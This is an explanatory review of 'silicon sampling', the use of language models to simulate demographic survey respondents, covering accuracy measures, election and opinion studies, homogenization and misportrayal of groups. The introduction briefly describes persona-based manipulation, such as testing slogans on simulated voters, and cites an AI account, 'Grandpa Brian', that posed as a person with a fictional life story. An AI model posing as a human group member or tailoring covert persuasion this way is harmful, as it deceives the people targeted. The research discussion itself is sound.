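# Simulating demographic groups with language models: validity as a research method and value for manipulation

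## What a simulated survey sample is and how its accuracy is measured

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces while playing respondents with stated characteristics. Instead of telephoning a thousand adults, a researcher describes a thousand adults to the model, one at a time, and has it answer as each of them would. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the term in a test of the model GPT-3 on American political surveys. Academics, market researchers and pollsters have since taken up the method. Gallup has begun research into whether it could work for its own business, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

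The main attraction of simulated samples is their low cost. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000, while Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for the simulated part of one study. Response rates among real people are also falling. According to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, the US labor force survey, which produces the unemployment rate, had a response rate of 64% in November 2025, whereas several major surveys had rates of 70% to 80% in the 2000s. Private polls have far lower rates. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for a February 2026 poll, counting people who refused at recruitment or dropped out later as nonrespondents. Simulation also lets researchers avoid asking people questions that could distress or endanger them. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues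 (2025), in *AI Automatons*, list sparing people possible harm among the purposes of systems that imitate humans.

The method can also be misused. Argyle and colleagues warned from the start that a model that reproduces a group's views could help someone target that group with misinformation, manipulation or fraud. Persona-based manipulation means covertly influencing people by using a model of their group to choose or tailor messages, or by posing as a member of a group. A manipulator might test fifty slogans on simulated voters and send out the one that did best, or write a different version for each kind of voter. Posing requires only an account with a plausible biography. Olteanu and colleagues cite "Grandpa Brian", an AI account run by Meta that described itself as an African-American retired entrepreneur and had an entirely fictional life story.

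### How a silicon sample is made

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Draw profiles. The researcher takes the characteristics of real people (age, sex, race, education, party and so on) from a census or a large survey.
2. Turn each profile into a persona, a short description of a person that the model must answer as.
3. Put the survey question to the model, with its answer options.
4. Record either one answer or a probability for each option.
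5. Weight the answers and add them up. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the personas but 25% of the population, each of their answers counts 1.25 times.

A persona prompt might read:

> You are a 67-year-old Black woman living in a small city in Georgia. You finished high school and have retired from a job in a hospital kitchen. You lean towards the Democratic Party and go to church most weeks. Answer the next question as this person would, with one letter only. Do you support or oppose a $15 federal minimum wage? A: support. B: oppose. C: not sure.

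Real profiles matter because the people who wrote the model's training text are not a representative sample of any country. A population's support for a policy is the share of people with each profile times the probability that such a person supports the policy, summed over all profiles. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the shares from a survey or census and used the model only to estimate the probabilities. Weighting the profiles correctly does not fix errors in those estimates.

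The results depend considerably on how the researcher records the model's answer. The simplest way is to let the model pick an option. A researcher with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead read off how likely it was to pick each option, or the researcher can ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each one. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared such methods using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between simulated and human shares (0 is a perfect match, 1 a total mismatch). For GPT-4, the distance was 0.23 with stated percentages, 0.28 when the model wrote out thirty sample answers, and 0.55 with the internal probabilities. The internal probabilities were therefore less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which requires no model and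 scores 0.36.

The internal probabilities are inaccurate because they concentrate on one or two options. Meister and colleagues told a model how biased a coin was and asked it for a flip. Its internal probabilities were badly wrong, although it could state the odds correctly. The pattern persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also describes stated percentages as closer to the distribution of human opinion, and in *BehaviorBench* (2026) most general-purpose models stated a population's shares more accurately than they simulated them.

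Researchers may not need personas if a model can state the percentages directly. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found that a panel of sixteen simulated individuals did not consistently outperform a single request for the percentages. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, encourage researchers to try prompts that ask the model for an expert's forecast instead of asking it to play a respondent. But a list of percentages contains no individual respondents, so researchers can't use it to check whether the people who oppose one policy also oppose another.

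### Four different targets

People who use silicon samples may be after any of these:

- the topline, which is the result for the whole population;
- a subgroup estimate, which is the result for one part of it, such as independents or adults under 30 (pollsters call this a crosstab);
- an individual's answer, meaning what one particular person would say;
- a treatment effect, which is the change that a message or other intervention causes. Researchers measure it by comparing randomly assigned groups.

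If a simulation got every individual's answer right, its subgroup estimates would also be right, and so would the topline if the subgroups were weighted correctly. The reverse is not true, because individual errors can cancel out within a subgroup and subgroup errors can cancel out in the topline. Accuracy on these three measures also doesn't show that a simulation can predict a treatment effect, because that is a difference between two situations and most surveys observe only one.

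A simulation's overall figure can be correct and still badly mislead. For example, if two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 40% of the second support a policy, overall support is 60%. Researchers then use two simulations to try to reproduce these figures.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Topline | Gap between groups | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 17% |
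| Simulation A | 95% | 25% | 60% | 70 points | 51% |
| Simulation B | 65% | 55% | 60% | 10 points | 1% |

Both topline estimates are exactly right, but every subgroup estimate is 15 points off. Simulation A overstates the difference between the groups, so a campaign relying on it would give up on the second group, where its support appears to be 25% but is actually 40%. Simulation B understates the difference, so a campaign relying on it would see hardly any reason to treat the groups differently.

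The standard summary of such errors is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between each simulated share and the matching human share, ignoring the sign. Here it is 0 points for the topline and 15 points for the subgroups, for both A and B. Ignoring the sign stops errors from cancelling, but it also hides the difference between the two simulations.

Correlation also does not distinguish A from B. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether simulated shares rise and fall with human ones. Both A and B score 1 across the two groups because both correctly put group 1 higher. Adding groups would not change this as long as the simulation stretched or shrank every difference between groups by the same factor. A high correlation is therefore evidence that a model ranks groups or questions correctly, but weak evidence that any particular percentage is right.

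A and B do differ in within-group variance, the amount of disagreement inside a group. For a yes-or-no question where a share p says yes, this variance equals p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and 0.25 at an even split. It averages 0.20 within the two real groups, about 0.12 in A, and about 0.24 in B. In A, simulated members of each group therefore agree with one another more than real members do, a fault known as homogenization. The last column of the table shows the share of all variation in answers that group membership accounts for; the rest is variation within groups.

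*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) ran this comparison on four models, using the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey across 63 countries. When the models stated percentages, they mostly came reasonably close to the overall spread of answers. They also behaved much like simulation A. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. Anthis and colleagues describe the general pattern as high diversity across groups with low diversity within them.

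A simulated sample can have accurate averages but too little variety in its answers. On a ten-point scale, a sample in which everybody answers 6 has the same mean as one in which half answer 3 and half answer 9. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average about 24% of that of the human answers in the World Values Survey, and the simulated answers were less varied on every question.

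### Individual answers

Individual accuracy is the share of people whose exact answer the simulation predicts. A researcher who picks a model by this measure may well pick the one that stereotypes most, as the two groups above show. Suppose a simulation knows the true shares and draws each person's answer at random from them. It will match a real person 68% of the time in group 1 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 52% of the time in group 2, for an average of 60%. Simulation A, which is wrong about both groups, averages 66%. The best possible score without further information is 70%, which a simulation gets by having everyone in group 1 support the policy and everyone in group 2 oppose it.

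An accuracy figure also means little without a baseline. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. It was right 58.9% of the time on the General Social Survey, and the best language model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, models that gave a single answer scored 14 to 22 points below the table. Models can do somewhat better when given more than demographics. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models a Taiwanese respondent's answers to one set of questions and had them predict the answers to others. They were right 52% of the time, within 6 points of a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. Digital twins extend this approach by simulating one particular person from that person's own interview or survey answers.

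Demographics can reveal only so much about a person. Gligorić gives the example of American women aged 66 to 70 whose daily food intake varies widely, even though they share a weight range and an ethnicity and none follows a special diet. Argyle and colleagues aimed for what they called algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely a model's answers for a group reproduce that group's real pattern of answers, including the links between answers. They never claimed to simulate specific individuals.

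The links between a person's answers can be wrong even when the percentages for every question are right. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single profile. They compared each human's distance to the most similar simulated respondent with the distance to the most similar other human. On their scale, a fresh human sample would score about 1, and higher is worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on American answers to the World Values Survey. A generator that drew each answer independently from the real percentages scored 1.16. Having those percentages gave the generator a slight advantage over the models, and some stronger models or settings matched or beat it. None did as well as a standard statistical model that also captured how pairs of answers go together.

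### Treatment effects

A simulation can closely estimate how many people support a policy but fail to estimate how much a message changes that support, or the reverse. Suppose a message raises support from 50% to 54%. A simulation that gives 52% both with and without the message is off by only 2 points each time but finds no effect. Another that gives 65% without the message and 69% with it is off by 15 points each time but finds the correct 4-point effect.

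In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested how closely a model's accuracy on individual answers is related to its accuracy on treatment effects. They had three language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behavior. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person, nearly as good as two ordinary regression models (23 to 24 points). But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10, close to zero. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that made the answers most realistic, the effect estimates got worse in 8 of 9 cases.

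The models were small and cheap (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so the size of these errors may not carry over to today's best models, though the warning about validation probably does. Checking a simulation against ordinary survey answers does not show whether it is accurate for testing messages.

A manipulator usually cares most about the treatment effect. Choosing among slogans only requires ranking their effects correctly, but tailoring messages requires knowing how a message's effect differs between groups, which may be harder to estimate. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), simulated participants can show whether an effect exists and in which direction, but not necessarily its size or how strongly it varies across groups.

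### The sampling floor

Real polls have errors too, so a simulation's error should be compared with the sampling floor, which is the error a real poll of the same size would have from random sampling alone. For a share p and n randomly chosen people, the typical (root-mean-square) error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 people and a 60/40 split, that is 4.9 percentage points, and the matching mean absolute error is about 3.9 points. Quadrupling the sample halves both errors. Pew's February 2026 poll, with 5,119 respondents, had a margin of error of 1.6 points.

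The floor is much higher for subgroups. A poll of 1,000 adults might include only 100 under the age of 30, so its estimate for them has the sampling error of a 100-person poll. If a simulated subgroup estimate differs from a published crosstab by 5 points, part of the difference may be the poll's error, and the simulation may be no less accurate than the crosstab. The 15-point errors of simulations A and B are much larger. Polling about seven random people in group 1 and eleven in group 2 would be as accurate.

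Interviewing more people brings a poll closer to the truth, but running 10,000 personas instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of what the model produces. It doesn't reduce the model's bias, so the size of a simulated sample doesn't indicate how accurate it is.

Bang and colleagues measure a simulator's accuracy in respondents. A simulator is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a sample of r randomly chosen people. Across 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 345 on the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on the other six programmes, which suggests that it had memorized some of the published results. Bang and colleagues therefore added an out-of-sample test of 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, whose results the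 models could not have seen in training. On this test, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. A simulator worth 49 respondents has a typical error of 7 percentage points on a question that splits 60/40.

In a separate set of weekly American polls, the best model estimated the answers of demographic and political subgroups about as accurately as polling 27 members of the group would. Assuming that every group thinks like the whole country was as accurate as polling 15 members. For broad groups such as men and women, that assumption was as accurate as polling 179 members, while the best model working without survey data was as accurate as polling 34. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied a lot. On the older surveys, a tenth of the questions produced half of the best model's squared error.

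## The first test: GPT-3 and American election surveys

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the model had no training as an assistant and could only continue a text, so Argyle and colleagues couldn't just tell it to play a voter. Instead, they wrote the start of a voter's self-description and let the model continue it. They called these openings backstories and took the facts in them from real respondents to American surveys.

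Argyle and colleagues wanted to know when a language model is faithful enough to human groups for social scientists to use it. They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

1. Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Backward continuity: people who read an answer can work out key facts about the persona behind it, such as its party.
3. Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
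4. Pattern correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human answers do.

Argyle and colleagues set no thresholds for meeting the criteria. They asked for repeated support across surveys, measures and groups, which leaves a lot to the researcher's judgment. A model that wrote convincing stereotypes could probably meet the first three criteria.

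### Votes in three elections

The backstories for the main test came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a leading academic survey of American voters. Each backstory gave up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings on seeing the American flag, and home state. The 2020 backstories lacked the flag question and home state.

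One backstory described a 29-year-old white churchgoer from Louisiana who was a strong Republican. It ended "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and Argyle and colleagues read off GPT-3's probabilities for the next word. They added up the probabilities of words such as "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican", did the same for Clinton, and rescaled the two sums to total 100%. This gave the man a 96% probability of voting for Trump. For the correlations and match rates below, they counted any Trump probability over 50% as a Republican vote.

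| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation | Votes matched | Votes matched, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so only the 2020 election was an out-of-sample test. The simulation's correlation with the survey was highest for that election, but so was its error in overall vote share, at 6 points. Between 2016 and 2020, Trump's share fell by 6.5 points among the survey's respondents but rose by 4 points in the simulation.

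The correlations make the simulated votes look closer to the real ones than they are. They are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each vote reflects an unobserved, continuous leaning and estimate how strongly the two sets of leanings correlate. If both sets of votes split evenly and the simulation matches a share m of the real votes, the tetrachoric correlation is sin(π(m − ½)). A match rate of 87% therefore gives 0.92, the figure for 2016. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of votes would be about 0.74.

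GPT-3's clear failure was with pure independents, who lean towards neither party. It matched 53% of their votes in 2020, where a coin flip would match 50%. Argyle and colleagues pointed out that these voters are also hard for political scientists to predict, because they are the most conflicted about the two parties and the least interested in politics.

High match rates can also hide failures. GPT-3 matched 95% of liberals' votes in 2016, but nearly all liberals voted for Clinton, so answering "Clinton" every time would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.25 for this group.

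### Word lists and links between answers

Another test used free-text questions from an earlier survey, which had asked Americans for four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for 2,107 of the respondents and had GPT-3 produce lists for them. The backstories were fairly crude, describing anyone aged 40 to 60 as "old" and anyone over 60 as "very old". For one strong Republican, a rich young white man, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist.

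Argyle and colleagues then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some human and some simulated. The judges thought that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of the simulated ones, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-3's lists mentioned social groups about 8 points more often than human lists and personality traits about 6 points less often. Each list had only four words, which gave judges little information, so these results are weak evidence of whether longer simulated texts would pass as human.

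The last test concerned the links between answers. Argyle and colleagues wrote mock interviews from the 2016 ANES that gave a person's real answers to eleven of twelve questions, and GPT-3 filled in the missing one. They measured the links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (knowing one answer doesn't help you guess the other) to 1 (one answer determines the other). The formula is V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))), where χ² measures how far the answers differ from what we would expect if the two questions were unrelated, n is the number of people, and k is the number of options on whichever question has fewer. In the earlier example of two groups and a policy, V is 0.41 for the real people, 0.71 for simulation A and 0.10 for simulation B.

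The mean difference between the human and simulated values of V was 0.026, so links between answers were about as strong in the simulated data as in the human data. This is the best result in the paper, because it covers demographic facts and habits as well as votes. But V measures only the strength of a link, so it would stay the same if the two groups swapped positions. Pairing each simulated answer with real answers from the same person also made the comparison easier, because GPT-3 did not have to give consistent answers for a whole invented person. The newer models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested fell short on that task.

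Argyle and colleagues saw their results as a reason for both worry and enthusiasm. They warned of private actors "who will inevitably employ these models for less noble ends". They called for clear ethical standards and argued that open research, accountable to the community, would help people recognize and prevent abuse. None of their studies measured whether a message changed anybody's mind, so the warning was a prediction based on how well GPT-3 imitated groups.

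### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) report much less favorable results in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) on a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had ChatGPT answer as each one 30 times, rating sixteen groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants, which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

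The overall simulated average for every group fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups were mostly in the right order. That is a lenient test, because a standard deviation here is around 20 points. When Bisbee and colleagues split the results by party and race, they found errors of 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did.

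The simulated answers were also only 40% as variable as the human ones, an early sign of homogenization. This matters even to a researcher who only uses a simulation to plan a study of real people. Suppose the study tests whether the gap between partisans' feelings towards their own side and the other side has grown since 2012. In the simulated data, the gap had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1, so the researcher would need 33 people for a 99% chance of detecting the growth. In the human data, it had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the researcher would need about 300 people for the same chance. A study with 33 real respondents would detect the real growth less than a third of the time.

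Social scientists usually care less about averages than about how characteristics relate to attitudes, such as whether older people feel colder towards a group than younger people with the same party and income. They estimate this with a regression, which gives each characteristic a coefficient for its own contribution. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on human and simulated ratings. The coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those they also had opposite signs. The simulated ratings reproduced the effect of ideology best and overstated the effect of party. They were far less accurate for the other characteristics.

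Averages can match while coefficients fail because opposite errors cancel in an average, as in simulations A and B, but pile up when a coefficient subtracts one group from another. Here is an invented example with four equally large groups rating immigrants:

| | Young Democrats | Older Democrats | Young Republicans | Older Republicans | Average | Party gap | Older minus young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
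| Real people | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 20 | −10 |
| Simulation | 78 | 80 | 30 | 32 | 55 | 48 | +2 |

The simulation gets the average exactly right but more than doubles the party gap. It also makes older people slightly warmer, when they are really 10 points colder. Low variability then makes this false age difference statistically significant. With 500 people in each age group and a standard deviation of 20 points within each, a 2-point difference is inside the margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the standard deviation is only 8 points, the margin shrinks to 1 point and the same difference falls outside it.

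### The same prompt, three months later

Bisbee and colleagues ran one of their simpler prompts in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to the April ones. OpenAI updated the model on June 25, and in July 48% of the ratings were higher than in April and 27% lower. Some differed by as much as 50 points. Among simulated members of the same party, the April and July ratings had almost no correlation. Bisbee and colleagues could only guess at the reason, because OpenAI did not publish what it had changed.

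In the April data, the gap between feelings towards Democrats and towards Republicans was about 6.5 times the gap in human responses, and this exaggerated hostility was the main finding of the initial analysis. Later runs reproduced it only for some groups and personas, so the researchers moved it out of the main article.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Argyle and colleagues had written "I am", whereas Bisbee and colleagues wrote "You are". A reviewer suspected that addressing the model as "you" brought out people's tendency to overestimate how extreme the other party is. Switching to "I am" reduced the exaggerated hostility but increased the average error for every rated group except liberals and Muslims. Neither wording was better in every respect, and a researcher with no human data for comparison would not have known which to choose.

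### Random silicon sampling

Both teams needed the characteristics of individual respondents, which a pollster does not have before running a survey. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used only the overall distribution of each of eight characteristics in the 2020 ANES, such as the share of women or of Republicans. They drew each characteristic separately to create 5,441 personas, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo simulate each one's vote.

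Among the real respondents, 58.9% chose Biden. Ten random samples of made-up people gave between 56.6% and 58.0%, and nine did not differ significantly from the survey. A sample built from the real individuals' profiles gave 55.6%, which was further from the survey result than any of the random samples.

This result is strange if the simulation works by understanding particular kinds of people, because drawing characteristics separately breaks the links between them. Black personas are as likely to be Republicans as white ones, and some strong Democrats call themselves extremely conservative. Yet the topline estimate lost little accuracy. It seems to depend mostly on how many personas there are of each party and ideology, and much less on whether the personas resemble real people. All ten samples also fell below the real figure, which points to a small bias.

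The method did much worse on ten other questions, including gender roles, climate change and gun regulation. Sun and colleagues measured the gaps with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The divergence averaged 0.0004 for the vote, but on the other questions it averaged 0.25 for white respondents, 0.58 for independents and 0.63 for Black respondents. Simulating an even split as 92% to 8% gives a divergence of about 0.6. A polling firm that trusted the method because it got the election right would have badly misjudged Black Americans' views on several of these issues.

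### How much party gives away

All three teams included party and ideology in the persona, so GPT-3 may have predicted votes from party alone rather than from a detailed picture of American society.

GPT-3 can be compared with a simple rule that needs no AI, which predicts that people vote for the party they belong to or lean towards and flips a coin for pure independents. If a tenth of voters are pure independents, this rule matches GPT-3's 87% for 2016 as long as 91% of the rest vote for their party. Loyalty around that level is normal in recent presidential elections.

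As a partial check, Argyle and colleagues removed facts from the 2016 backstories and had GPT-3 predict the votes again. Party was more useful than ideology, but no single fact accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. Even without party and ideology, the eight remaining facts together predicted votes better than any one of them alone, so GPT-3 did combine several clues. Some facts, such as home state, made the predictions slightly worse.

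The rest of the evidence supports the critics. GPT-3's predictions for pure independents were close to guesses, even though it still had their race, religion, age and often their ideology. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rivaled GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so the task can't have required much knowledge. Bisbee and colleagues found that a persona with only political facts produced about the same error as the full persona, so age, race, gender, education and income together added almost no accuracy. When they removed the political facts instead, errors rose sharply for the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

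The objection largely holds for the vote test, which mainly shows that GPT-3 could predict how American partisans vote. That may be enough for forecasting, but it is weak evidence that a model can reproduce how older Black women differ from other Democrats, and a simulation of demographic groups has to get that kind of difference right. The objection has less force against the comparison of links between answers, which also covered topics such as churchgoing and education.

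### Old models and lasting problems

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so their errors are a poor guide to current models, both in size and in kind. One fault, exaggerated hostility, appeared and disappeared within three months in 2023. The procedure was still in use in 2025, when Verasight followed it to simulate 1,500 respondents to one of its own polls.

Other objections apply to the method with any model. Most political predictions will look good if the persona includes party, so a fair test compares them with a simple rule based on party. Researchers can also try several prompts and keep the one whose results they like, so Bisbee and colleagues raise the idea of registering prompts in advance. A company can change or withdraw its model at any time. Researchers can avoid that by running an open model on their own computers, although in 2023 this required scarce hardware and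 more programming skill. It is less clear whether low variability is a problem with the method or only with ChatGPT, but Chen and colleagues also found too little disagreement within groups in models from 2026.

The two teams disagree most about how far a model's success on one test predicts its success on others. Argyle and colleagues proposed that once researchers have established a model's fidelity in a domain, they could use it there before collecting human data, or without collecting any. Bisbee and colleagues doubted that good results in one setting would hold in another. They considered their own test easy for ChatGPT because it used a famous American survey from years that the training text covered. The results were often worse when they tried other questions, other American surveys and other countries.

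## How models portray race, gender and nationality

Votes are a poor test of how well a model portrays race or gender, because party alone predicts most of them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues looked at social groups more directly, comparing models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" therefore counts for less than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". Models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans. Telling a model to answer as a member of one of 60 demographic groups brought its answers closer to that group's, but they still differed.

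*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang) proposed a test for caricature based on two properties. Individuation means that a persona changes the model's answers at all. Exaggeration means that the answers dwell on the persona's identity more than on the topic. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives an example that fits exaggeration well. When asked for the thoughts of a person with impaired vision on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

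### Members' and outsiders' answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether a persona resembles the members of a group or other people's idea of them. They chose 16 American identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 people. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) each gave 100 answers for every persona.

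Everyone answered in free text. One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about political topics on which the groups being compared differ most, such as immigration or gun regulation. Some participants also did labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

Wang and colleagues turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings were close together. They checked whether a model's answer was nearer to the closest answer from a group member or the closest from an outsider. Five other measures used word overlap, average distances or ratings on a five-point scale. With six measures and four models, each question had 24 comparisons.

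On the question about life in America, the model was significantly closer to outsiders than to group members in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, it was closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The labelling tasks showed no such effect. If the models were equally close to both groups, about one comparison in 40 would give such a result by chance, so even 26 of 48 is far more than expected. However, the six measures all use the same answers, so they are not independent evidence.

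Wang and colleagues explain the misportrayals by noting that online text rarely records who wrote it, and that when a text names an identity, the writer may well be an outsider. White Americans seldom mention their own race, though others mention it. Others also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This would explain why the misportrayed groups include both a majority and some small minorities.

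Two facts in the appendix weaken the result. For many of the identities, members and outsiders did not answer very differently, so being "closer to outsiders" may mean little. The differences were clearest for Black people and Black women. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers for four identities and suspected chatbot use by 8 of the 100 outsiders imitating women, but by none of the 100 women. For non-binary people, the researcher suspected 6 outsiders and 2 members. Wang and colleagues left these answers in the data. A few chatbot-written answers from outsiders could easily be the closest match for many of a model's answers, so part of the result for women and non-binary people may be an artifact.

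### Less variety than in real groups

The evidence that models flatten groups is stronger. On nearly every measure, for nearly every identity, all four models gave less varied answers than real members did. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Simulated non-binary people often made the same complaint, that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they".

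Newer models still have both faults. In October 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko compared whole sets of answers and also measured how far each simulated respondent was from the nearest real one. A score of 1 means the simulated respondent was as close as another real person would be. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey, so its simulated people stayed close to some real people, while other real people had no counterpart. Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21 on American election questions, so some of its simulated people were unlike anyone in the survey. Kumagae and Kaneko liken the first pattern to flattening and the second to misportrayal, although they had no outsiders' answers to compare.

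Simulating more people barely improves how well models cover real people. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models still covered the real people less well than another 100 humans would. Extending the trend suggests that the models would need at least 500,000 simulated respondents to do as well as those 100 humans. Adjusting the models' answer percentages on every question to match the human percentages narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

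### The label as a harm in itself

Wang and colleagues argue that replacing people in this way is harmful as well as inaccurate, because it continues a history of outsiders speaking for marginalized groups. For example, relatives and caretakers of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment when autistic people preferred accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people. Flattening adds to this harm by hiding differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

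They also object to describing a persona only by an identity label, such as "a Black woman", because this presents race and gender as the reason her answers differ from other people's and can make such differences seem innate and fixed. With that persona, GPT-4 opened answers with "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while with a White man persona it used "Hey buddy".

Polls also group answers by race, but those answers come from real people who were free to disagree with one another. A model simulating a group has little to go on except the label. The argument is still mostly a moral one, since Wang and colleagues did not test whether reading simulated answers makes anyone's view of a group more rigid.

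Some researchers give models identities only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues found that these identities don't need to include race or gender. They had models comment on chatbots in therapy, an app for renting personalities and a friend's move to another planet. Some personas had only a Myers-Briggs personality type, a star sign or a few random facts, such as owning a cat named George. For every model, at least one of these types of persona produced as wide a range of answers as the demographic personas, or wider.

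When the identity does matter, names may work better than labels. Prompting models with names such as "Darnell Pierre" made their simulated answers for Black men and women more like those of real Black men and women, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. The benefit was less consistent for White men and women. Names can't indicate that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so this method can't help with two of the groups that the models portrayed worst.

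Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, did not restore the missing variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish that matched human variety in word choice but not in meaning.

### Groups that do not add up

In a real survey, the answers of Catholic women, Protestant women and all other women add up to the answers of all women. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested whether simulated answers add up too. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorized immigration, first with no persona and then with personas that added sex, race, education and religion one at a time. The most detailed version had 395 personas, which they weighted to match the population.

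When Li and colleagues gave simulated respondents up to three characteristics, GPT-4 and the largest Llama most often answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. After they added religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About 50% of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second. The simulated answers probably shifted because the models treated a religious label as a strong sign of opposition to abortion, although many religious Americans support abortion rights.

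The immigration answers were more consistent, mostly because nearly every persona gave the same answer. This also made the models look accurate. All four had a 55% chance of matching a random real person, compared with 45% for a simulation that drew answers from each group's true percentages. Li and colleagues used the models' internal probabilities, which tend to concentrate on one option, so other ways of recording answers might produce a less extreme result. The inconsistency on abortion is still a serious problem for anyone who simulates subgroups, because the result depends on how many characteristics the researcher includes.

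### Countries as labels

Models portray nationality in much the same way. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) used two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate how 685 people in each of 30 countries would answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The main measure was the correlation, for each question, between simulated and real country averages.

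| What Qwen used | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same, plus country | 0.52 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 characteristics | 0.44 |
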